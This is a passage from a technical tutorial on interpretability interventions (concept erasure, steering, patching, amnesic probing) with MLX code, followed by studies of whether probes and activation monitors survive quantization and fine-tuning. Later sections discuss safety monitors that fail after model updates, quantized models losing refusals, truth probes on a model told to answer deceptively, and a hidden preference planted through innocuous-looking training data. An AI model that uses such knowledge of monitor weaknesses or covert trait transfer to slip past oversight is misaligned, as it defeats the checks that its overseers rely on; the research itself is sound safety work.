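**Erasing all linear information.** After the removal of one probe's direction, a new probe can often still read the concept. *LEACE* (2023), named after its method, least-squares concept erasure, proves when this is impossible. No linear classifier trained with a convex loss can beat a constant guess if, and only if, all classes have the same mean activation. For two classes, the formula simplifies to

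h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference-in-means direction, Σ is the covariance of all the activations, and w is the weight vector of the covariance-corrected probe, up to a constant factor. The edit uses w to measure how far an activation leans towards one class, then subtracts the matching amount of Δμ. Choosing w = Σ⁻¹Δμ keeps the average change to the activations as small as possible. Any w for which w·Δμ isn't zero would also make the class means equal, so a researcher with few examples can use the regularised version, (Σ + γI)⁻¹Δμ.

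In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the class means differ by (1, 0), but the best probe has weights (1, −0.8).

| Edit | Accuracy of a new probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 |
| Remove the best probe's direction | 59% | 0.37 |
| Remove the difference in means | 50% | 1.25 |
| LEACE | 50% | 0.61 |

Removing the direction of the most accurate probe leaves part of the concept readable. Removing the difference-in-means direction erases the concept but changes the activations about twice as much as LEACE does.

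To check the erasure, a researcher trains a new probe on the edited activations. AUROC can mislead here. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes when their means are equal. If one class always scores 0, and the other scores −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. The guarantee applies to convex losses, such as logistic regression's, so the new probe's loss is the better check.

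**Adding a direction**, or steering, pushes activations towards one class:

h′ = h + αû

A natural value for α is the distance between the class means. If a push towards "plural" makes the model write "are" after a singular subject, the push is sufficient to change the output.

**Patching** copies an activation from one prompt (the donor) into a run on another, as in the earlier capture test with France and Germany. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also describes a narrower version, which copies only the value along one direction:

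h′ = h + (û·(h_donor − h))û

If M is −3 for the singular prompt, 3 for the plural donor and 1.5 after the patch, the patch recovers (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 75% of the difference.

| Intervention | What an effect supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction | The model needs something along it | Whether that is the concept |
| Erase linear information | The model needs information a linear probe can read here | Whether a correlate is responsible |
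| Add a direction | The push is enough to change the output | Whether the model ever does this by itself |
| Patch one direction | The donor's value along it is enough | Whether the model normally uses this route |
| Patch the whole activation | This layer and position carry enough to change the answer | Which of the information matters |

### Running them in MLX

mlx-lens and mlxterp already cover adding a vector and patching a whole activation. Removal and erasure depend on the activation itself, so they need a function that runs inside the forward pass. The wrapper below works with any of the four interventions on a Llama model loaded through mlx-lm. `u`, `w`, `mu` and `delta` are float32 MLX arrays with 2,048 numbers each, and `donor` is a recorded last-token activation.

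```python
class Edit:
    def __init__(self, layer, fn):
        self.layer, self.fn = layer, fn
    def __call__(self, *args, **kwargs):
        h = self.layer(*args, **kwargs)
        return self.fn(h.astype(mx.float32)).astype(h.dtype)
    def __getattr__(self, name):      # pass on the layer's settings
        return getattr(self.layer, name)

def remove(h):
    return h - ((h - mu) @ u)[..., None] * u

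def erase(h):
    return h - ((h - mu) @ w)[..., None] * delta / (w @ delta)

def add(h):
    return h + alpha * u

def patch(h):                         # last token only
    last = h[:, -1:]
    last = last + ((donor - last) @ u)[..., None] * u
    return mx.concatenate([h[:, :-1], last], axis=1)

layers = model.model.layers
original = layers[8]
layers[8] = Edit(original, remove)
try:
    logits = model(mx.array([ids]))[0, -1]
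    mx.eval(logits)
finally:
    layers[8] = original
```

If the function returns `h` unchanged, the logits should match the original model's. After `remove`, the coordinate along `u` should be the same for every prompt, apart from rounding.

The first three functions edit every token. This matters for removal because if only the last token loses its number information, attention in later layers can copy it again from "keys". But a probe trained on last tokens may not fit the other positions, where μ and Δμ can differ. A researcher can estimate μ and Δμ at all the edited positions or, if the edit has to stay at one token, try several layers. `patch` is meant for a single forward pass, because during generation it would overwrite every new token.

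### Controls

Almost any edit changes the output a little, so an effect needs a comparison with random directions. For steering, the random vector should have the same length. For removal, it isn't enough to remove one random direction, because in a space with 2,048 coordinates a random direction accounts on average for only 1/2,048 of an activation's squared length. The probe's direction may account for far more. A fairer control subtracts the same amount along a random unit vector r:

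h′ = h − (û·(h − μ))r

A second set of controls should use difference-in-means directions computed from shuffled labels, because activations normally vary along them. The p-value is calculated as it was for shuffled labels, so with ten random directions it can't be below 1/11, or about 0.09.

The second control is a check on unrelated abilities. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered models towards particular answers and measured the side effects on 50 unrelated prompts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

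KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t)·log[p(t)/q(t)]

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of token t before and after the edit. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. An edit to grammatical number should leave arithmetic and geography prompts near zero. Some concepts, such as part of speech, matter for nearly all text, so their removal will legitimately cause damage everywhere.

The output also has to stay coherent. If an edit makes the model produce gibberish, M may fall towards zero for reasons unrelated to number. For questions with fixed answers, the researcher can count how many outputs are still valid answers. For free text, they can read a sample and compare its length and repetitiveness with the unedited model's output. They should also check the distribution of answers, because a model that chooses "B" for every question is coherent but no longer responds to the questions.

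### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues developed amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's activations before measuring the model's behaviour. They trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until the classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common class. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages for BERT's last layer, which has 768 coordinates. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

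| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The model clearly uses part of speech but apparently not phrase boundaries. The grammatical relations result is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly all the information, whatever those directions encode. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, though six points are too few to establish much.

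In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. The effect was larger in the middle layers than at the last layer, so the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. A finding that the model doesn't use a property applies only to the layer, task and kind of input tested.

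The types of errors are stronger evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information than the overall drop in accuracy. Removing that information cut accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In 12,700 places where a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark belonged, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. Losing part-of-speech information should cause this mistake, and general damage to the model wouldn't obviously do so.

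Removing a property may also remove information that accompanies it. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained only the final prediction step. For part of speech, this restored the lost accuracy, but for grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 74%. In that case, the procedure had also removed other information.

LEACE removes far fewer dimensions. In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags, it removed 17, while the iterative method removed 360. The iterative method did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The earlier peak may have come largely from the iterative method removing information other than part of speech.

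*LEACE* also describes *concept scrubbing*, which erases a concept at every layer. Each eraser must be fitted on activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. Scrubbing part of speech raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A less precise eraser raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on part of speech.

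### Brackets and attention

With an artificial task, researchers can know in advance which information a model needs. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets. After `([{`, for example, the only correct closing bracket is `}`, because it matches the most recently opened bracket, called the top of the stack. Three quantities describe the structure: the top of the stack, the depth (here 3) and the distance between brackets in the tree formed by their nesting.

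Depth, distance and the top of the stack were all decodable, though not equally well. The predictions of linear probes correlated at 0.67 with depth and 0.35 with distance. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly, and the second layer attended almost exclusively to it. Removing the depth directions didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions had no effect either, while removing two random ones lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from the closing bracket to the top of the stack, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

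The probe's directions seem to help the model find the right bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed them from the vectors that attention compares, instead of from the residual stream, attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Their conclusion that the model uses only the top of the stack is therefore too strong.

The main comparison also uses different interventions for different variables. Removing the *top-of-stack* direction from the residual stream had a much smaller effect than blocking attention, so testing all three variables by removing their directions would have made them all look unimportant. The probes read the output of the final block. If the removal happened there too, as the description suggests, it couldn't have affected the attention step, which comes earlier. A more informative test would remove each variable before the step that might need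 it.

Sharma and colleagues located that step by patching whole activations. They changed an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing one, then patched in activations from the correct sequence at the closing position. Patches before the second layer's attention recovered none of the correct predictions, and patches after it recovered all of them. Full recovery was guaranteed after that attention step, because from there on the prediction depends only on the activation at that position, so the useful evidence is where the jump occurs.

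### Which part of a truth probe matters

A probe's direction may combine parts that the model uses with parts it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two for a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False" to factual statements.

They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

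h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each of the dictionary's 16,384 directions dᵢ is called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features. The probe's score is roughly Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ), so |w·dᵢ| measures how strongly the probe would respond to feature i. One ranking ordered the features by this value. A second used the gradient of logit("True") − logit("False") with respect to fᵢ, which measures how much a small change in the feature's strength would affect the answer. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top 100 features.

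Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Every output remained a valid "True" or "False". On statements not used to rank the features, the gap was smaller: 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

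They also compared other ways of choosing sets of 16 features. The whole-direction figure comes from a separate run of the same design.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | not given |
| Features chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
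| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The first row shows that the probe's direction affects the answers, so the model doesn't ignore what the probe reads. The second row suggests why alignment alone is a poor guide. A feature can point in the same direction as the probe but rarely be active, so removing it does almost nothing. Size doesn't explain the result, because the best-aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the shared ones only 5.7%.

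It is less clear that the features represent truth. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign of a causal truth signal. But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so 12.1% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4.4% of the "False" answers. A feature that only made the word "True" more likely could produce the same pattern. Changing the answer words, for instance to "A" for true and "B" for false, would help distinguish such a feature from one that represents truth.

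### Directions that matter but don't steer

Even if removing a direction changes the output, adding it may not do the opposite. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question ten times, and Liu called a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got that question right at least 60% of the time.

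A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the larger class. The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, but the balanced accuracy was 62.3%. The signal was real but weak. Liu then steered the model in 29 ways, varying the direction, layer and strength, on 1,273 test questions. None of them reliably improved accuracy. One main method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.4, so a small benefit is still possible.

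In the runs Liu examined, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but it corrected fewer answers than it made wrong and shifted the model towards one answer option. Steering along a direction shared by several types of error lowered the score by 12.1 points. As a positive control, Liu used the same code to steer a behaviour already known to respond to steering, and the steering worked.

Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing each of ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Liu attributes the drop to LEACE in the abstract, but removed the difference in means and didn't test LEACE itself. A variant that partly corrected for the covariance lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. According to Liu, the direction may overlap with information the model needs for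 medical reasoning, or the model may need the direction itself.

Timing may also explain why steering failed. The probe read the end of the finished answer. At the end of the prompt, accuracy was only 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the signal appeared while the model was writing, and some of it may have been a consequence of the error, in which case changing it wouldn't correct the error. The signal can still help decide which answers to distrust, even if the model doesn't use it.

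Removal and steering also gave conflicting results in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026). The study tested eight models on questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a probe recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer only 35% to 52.5% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and Zhang took the main direction along which activations differed between paired prompts with opposite answers. Removing it reduced the KL divergence between the paired outputs by 96%, but changing only the value along it didn't reliably change the answers. Patching in the whole activation from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers.

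The 96% reduction is weaker evidence of necessity than it looks, because the method itself accounts for part of it. The direction captures the main difference between the paired activations, and it was removed near the end of the model, where little computation remained to separate them again. LEACE, which erases linear information about the answer, reduced the divergence by only 22%, so much of the larger effect may come from other differences between the prompts. The successful patch doesn't isolate the direction's effect either, because it copied the donor's entire activation.

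Steering can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer. Billa used the logit lens to measure how often the correct token ranked first at each layer. Across 24 concepts, the highest score at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma 2 2B, steering a sequence such as the days of the week had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 24 of 26. At such late layers, however, the added vector may raise the answer's logit almost directly, which would change the output without showing that the model uses the direction to compute its answer.

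Gradients offer another way to choose where to intervene. With g as the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to an activation, the share that lies along the probe's direction is

Σ(û·g)² / Σ‖g‖²

In a model with 2,048 coordinates, a random direction would have an average share of 1/2,048. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) developed this measure for whole probe subspaces in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where they also subtract the result for a control task. A high share means small changes along the direction affect the loss, but it doesn't show how the output would change. In the truth-probe study, removing the features with the largest gradients flipped few answers, so the measure can't replace an intervention.

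### When an intervention has no effect

The model may hold several copies of the information. Sharma and colleagues also trained four small models to match verbs to their subjects. In three of them, blocking one attention connection in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also passed the information through its first layer, so accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both routes. Someone who studied only that model and blocked only the second-layer connection might have concluded that it didn't matter.

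Removal can also be incomplete. Even perfect linear erasure leaves nonlinear information, which later layers may make linearly readable again. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. After removal from the later layers, they lost 17 to 46. A researcher should therefore train new probes on both the edited layer and the layers after it. If these probes can still read the concept, a null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, and the next test is to erase the concept at every layer.

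An insensitive measure such as accuracy can miss a real effect that logit differences reveal. If removing "plural" lowers M from 6 to 1, the model still writes "are", so its accuracy doesn't change, although it has lost most of its preference for that word. A positive control, like Liu's, shows whether the code and the measure can detect an effect.

### When an effect misleads

Large edits can push activations to values that never occur in normal use, where the model's response reveals little about how it usually works. To check, a researcher can compute how unusual an edited activation is:

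D² = (h′ − μ)ᵀ(Σ + γI)⁻¹(h′ − μ)

For a step of a given size, this distance is larger in directions where activations vary little. D² for the edited activations should be similar to D² for unedited activations from new prompts. Testing several strengths also helps, because a steady rise in M from small pushes onwards is more convincing than a change that appears only at a strength that also damages unrelated answers.

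Even a moderate edit can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes this problem. Suppose a feed-forward network outputs two numbers, (x₁, x₂). The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but increasing it would cause later layers to raise M. The model gets grammatical number from elsewhere.

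The direction û = (1, 1)/√2 separates the two classes perfectly. Patching its value from a plural prompt into a singular one gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second value rises to 1, which never happens in normal use, and M rises with it. The direction seems to carry grammatical number to the output, even though the model doesn't use one half of it and the other half is constant in normal use.

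Patching the network's whole output exposes the problem, because the result is (1, 0) and M doesn't change. If one direction has a much larger effect than the whole output that contains it, an idle route is a likely reason. This comparison works for a single attention or feed-forward module but not for the residual stream, where the whole activation also carries the information the model uses. D² can help there, because x₂ normally doesn't vary, so even a small change in it makes D² large. Directions found by searching for the strongest effect are especially prone to this problem. The difference in means in this example would be (2, 0), and patching along it has no effect.

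An edit removes or adds whatever its direction represents, including a confound. If every plural sentence in the training data is also longer, erasing "plural" may erase length too. To separate the two, the researcher computes the direction on the crossed dataset from the previous section, which balances long and short sentences across singular and plural, and then measures M for each combination. An effect that appears only in long sentences would suggest that length plays a part.

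## Whether results from a quantized model hold for other versions

A researcher can run all the tests so far on a single 4-bit copy of a model, which may be the only copy that fits on a Mac with little memory. Other people will run the same model at 16 bits, compress it with different software or fine-tune it. Each of these changes the activations, so a probe result from one copy may not hold for another.

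### What 4-bit storage changes

When MLX rounds weights to the form scale × q + offset, the size of the error depends on the range of weights in each group. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits divide this range into 15 steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the lowest value, so it gets q = 8 and becomes 0.10. Rounding changes no weight by more than 0.025. If the largest weight were 1.20 instead, the steps would double to 0.10, and so would the largest possible error for every weight in the group. With smaller groups, such an outlier affects fewer weights. Eight bits give 255 steps, so the largest possible error is 17 times smaller than with four.

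Quantized copies of the same model can differ in group size and number of bits. mlx-lm writes both into the model's `config.json` file, and a researcher should report them with the probe.

The activations keep their wider format, usually 16 bits, so quantization affects them only through the errors in the weights. If eᵢ is the error in weight wᵢ, one output of a layer's weight matrix becomes

Σ(wᵢ + eᵢ)xᵢ = Σwᵢxᵢ + Σeᵢxᵢ

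Converting the model fixes the errors eᵢ, but the last sum also depends on the input x. Part of that sum is the same for every prompt and shifts all the activations together. The rest varies from prompt to prompt and acts like noise, which affects a probe differently from a shift.

### Rounding during computation

Even two runs of the same 16-bit model can give slightly different activations, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps can change the result. For example, the bfloat16 numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. A GPU may split long sums differently for different batch sizes, so a prompt's activations can depend on how many other prompts are in the batch.

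In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes to detect spam messages or favourable film reviews from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Khatri then applied each probe to activations from runs with other batch sizes (4, 8 or 16) and number formats (float32, bfloat16 or float16). At the last prompt token, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. When the model ran in float32 and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

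Probes on generated text were less stable, because a tiny difference in the logits can change which token the model picks. With bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and by token 20 the two runs differed for 25% of prompts. The table shows how often the probe's classification changed between two runs.

| Token the probe reads | Same text in both runs | Different text |
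|---|---|---|
| 5th generated | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most of the changed verdicts therefore came from changed text. At token 20, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average, because about as many verdicts became right as became wrong. Someone who relies on a probe's verdict for a particular request should count changed verdicts as well as compare accuracies.

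Khatri used NVIDIA L4 and A100 GPUs. Apple's GPUs run different code, so the rates on a Mac could differ. He also left the weights unquantized, so his results describe the noise between two copies with identical weights. His two tasks were fairly easy, and a probe's verdicts would probably change more often if its examples were closer to the threshold.

To compare a 4-bit copy with a 16-bit one, a researcher should run the same saved token IDs through both. If each copy generates its own answer, the texts will soon diverge, and the comparison will mix the effects of quantization and different wording.

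### How similar two directions should be

A common way to compare two versions of a model is to compute the difference-in-means direction in each and take the cosine between them. Two samples of prompts give slightly different directions even in the same model, so whether a cosine of 0.98 means near-perfect agreement depends on how precisely the data determine each direction.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a formula for this sampling noise. Suppose each class has n prompts, the activations have d coordinates, each coordinate has standard deviation σ within a class, and the true class means are a distance δ apart. The researcher splits the prompts into two halves and computes a direction from each.

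1. A class mean from n/2 prompts has a variance of 2σ²/n in each coordinate. Subtracting two such means gives a variance of 4σ²/n.
2. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average in their dot product, which has an expected value of δ².
3. The noise does add to each direction's squared length, which becomes δ² + 4dσ²/n on average.

Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives

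expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ

Varshney calls this value the noise floor. He compared harmful requests with harmless instructions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using n = 89, d = 1,536 and a measured ρ of 61.33:

κ = 89 · 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 218

1/(1 + 4/218) ≈ 0.982

The floor can be far lower for a concept that separates the classes less clearly. With 200 prompts per class, 2,048 coordinates and ρ = 10, κ is about 9.8 and the floor is 0.71. A cosine of 0.75 between two copies would then not be evidence that quantization had changed anything.

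Varshney simulated quantization in groups, with a scale and an offset for each group, as in MLX. The cosine between the quantized and 16-bit directions was 0.9999 at 8 bits (an angle of about 1 degree) and 0.9647 at 4 bits (about 15 degrees). Because quantization might also make the estimate noisier, he checked the 4-bit value with a split-half test as well as the formula. He split the prompts in half 200 times within the 4-bit model, and the directions from the two halves had an average cosine of 0.9803 with a standard deviation of 0.0052. He concluded that the direction had rotated, because 0.9647 is below 0.9699, which is two standard deviations under that average.

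The test is cautious, partly because a direction computed from half the prompts is noisier than one computed from all 89. The 4-bit and 16-bit directions also came from the same prompts, so they share much of their sampling noise and should agree better than two halves do. A cosine below the floor is therefore good evidence of a rotation, but a cosine above it doesn't prove that the direction stayed the same. For the 8-bit copy, Varshney claims only that he detected no movement.

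He applies the same reasoning to Chhabra and Khalili, who published a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of an original and a compressed model but did not report how many prompts they used. Depending on that number and on the separation between the classes, 0.996 could be above or below the floor, so a reader can't tell from it whether the direction survived compression.

### Why AUROC misses a shifted threshold

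Comparing a probe's AUROC on the two copies avoids this problem, but AUROC doesn't measure whether scores fall on the correct side of the threshold. If quantization adds the same amount to every score, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but some scores may cross the threshold at zero.

Suppose two dangerous requests score 1.2 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score −0.3 and −0.9. The AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0 classifies all four correctly. If every score falls by 1.5, the dangerous requests score −0.3 and −1.1, and the harmless ones −1.8 and −2.4. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe now misses both dangerous requests.

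Varshney created artificial data to compare such a shift with a weakening of the signal. "Slope" and "R²" describe a straight line fitted to predict the new scores from the old ones.

| Change to the activations | Slope | R² | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.804 | 73.5% |
| Large shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.804 | 55.0% |
| Signal weakened to 0.6 of its strength | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.759 | 67.5% |
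| Signal weakened to 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.670 | 57.9% |

The two problems need different repairs. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the large shift, but only 17% and 37% of the losses from the weakened signals. A comparison between copies should therefore include the scores themselves. Since the data are artificial, they don't measure how often quantization causes either problem in practice.

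### What happened to real probes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on the 16-bit versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to quantized copies. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe prompts mixed with similar-sounding harmless ones. Duan tested five compression methods, some at 8 bits and some at 4, but used three of them only on Qwen.

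Across 840 combinations of model, probe, layer, method and training sample, the median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.006, depending on the type of method. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases and never fell below 0.70. This is the best evidence here that a probe's ranking of examples changes little after quantization. But the 840 cases are not independent, because they come from two models and four concepts, and many differ only in the layer or the random sample of training examples. AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold, so these figures can't reveal whether quantization shifts the threshold a probe needs.

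A 15-degree rotation at 4 bits might seem to conflict with these results, but it needn't reduce AUROC much. If the classes form two round clouds of equal spread, a probe that points θ away from the best direction keeps a share cos θ of their separation. With scores that are normally distributed,

AUROC = Φ(separation/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the separation is in standard deviations. For an AUROC of 0.93, the separation is about 2.09. A rotation of 15 degrees reduces it to 2.01, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A direction can therefore move measurably while the probe's ranking stays nearly the same.

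### When the behaviour changes and the direction doesn't

Quantization can change a model's behavior even when a probe's results stay the same. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested quantized copies of six models for text quality and refusal of harmful requests. Some of the worst cases were the small Llama models that suit a Mac. The table gives changes in percentage points for two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. BERTScore measures how closely a model's text matches a reference answer.

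| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |

The number of bits doesn't explain these losses. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit variant of the GGUF file format, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, according to a judge model. By the same measure, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

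Kadadekar also looked for warning signs inside the models with four measurements. He calls them probes, but none is a classifier trained to detect a concept. One was the cosine similarity between the refusal directions of the original and compressed models, which stayed above 0.97 in every compressed copy he measured, including those that had stopped refusing. The other three also did little to separate the dangerous copies from the rest, but with only 17 model versions, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

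These results are compatible with Duan's because Duan's probes classify requests, and a model may still represent a request as dangerous even if its later layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. Neither study tested this explanation by training probes on the copies that no longer refused. To claim that a model *uses* a direction, a researcher should repeat the intervention on every copy the claim covers.

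Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured both a direction and a behaviour in the same copies of a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a version of the model that had been told to love pandas. The sequences never mention pandas, but the fine-tuned model named the panda as its favourite animal 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 17% for a control trained on ordinary sequences. They then compressed both models to 4 bits with two methods whose rounding errors had almost the same total size. One method raised the fine-tuned model's panda answers to 61–67%, and the other lowered them to 28–30%. The control stayed near 17% with both methods.

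To find out why, they shuffled the first method's rounding errors within each group of 64 weights, which kept the size of every error and changed only which weight it affected. Depending on the shuffle, the preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. Under the method that strengthened the preference, the direction that fine-tuning had added at layer 14 kept a cosine of about 0.9 with its 16-bit version. They didn't measure this direction under the other method.

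The study covers one model and one harmless preference. When Masud and Shefa taught the preference openly, with text about pandas, both methods left it almost unchanged, so most behaviours may be less fragile than a preference that isn't taught openly. Still, a behavioural result from a 4-bit MLX copy may not hold for a 4-bit copy made by another method.

Results about individual neurons need a similar check. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization had no drastic overall effect. For instance, the share of neurons that are almost always inactive hardly changed. But in the first layer of Mistral 7B, 513 neurons contributed strongly to the model's answers at 16 bits, compared with 142 at 4 bits. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4 points, but the 8-bit version of one small model, Phi-2, lost 17 points on film reviews.

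### Fine-tuned and distilled versions

Fine-tuning is usually a bigger risk to a probe than quantization, because it changes the weights in order to change the model's behaviour. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. QLoRA does the same with a quantized model, and mlx-lm uses it to fine-tune a 4-bit copy.

In Duan's tests, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA and in 54% after QLoRA. It ended up below 0.70 in about 14% of cases for both. He describes QLoRA as the most damaging update, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the LoRA figure averages three kinds of fine-tuning (general instructions, safety and privacy), while the QLoRA figure covers only safety.

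The concept being probed mattered as much as the method. His published counts imply that fine-tuning caused such a drop in 82% to 86% of cases for the personal-data probes, but in only 8% to 12% for the probes that separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound similar.

The information had mostly survived. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The researcher runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and gives the result to the old probe:

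score = w·(Ah_new) + b

The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was fairly lenient. A case counted as repaired if the map recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. For the personal-data probes, the map restored AUROC to 0.853–0.861, about the same as the original 0.855. The repair requires access to both models.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports much better transfer for probes that detect unsafe prompts. The probes were trained on four base models and applied unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on reasoning generated by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The difference-in-means direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed only by −0.011 to +0.027.

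The two studies agree more than they seem to. The transfer study used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process. Duan also used XSTest for his most stable probe. Both studies therefore found good transfer on XSTest, but this is weak evidence about probes for personal data or other concepts.

In all four distilled models, the rotation also reduced the old probe's separation less than the formula for round clouds predicts. For the distilled Llama model, a probe trained on that model itself had an AUROC of 0.930. By the formula, a 35-degree rotation should reduce this to about 0.89, but the old probe scored 0.897. Some of the movement was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

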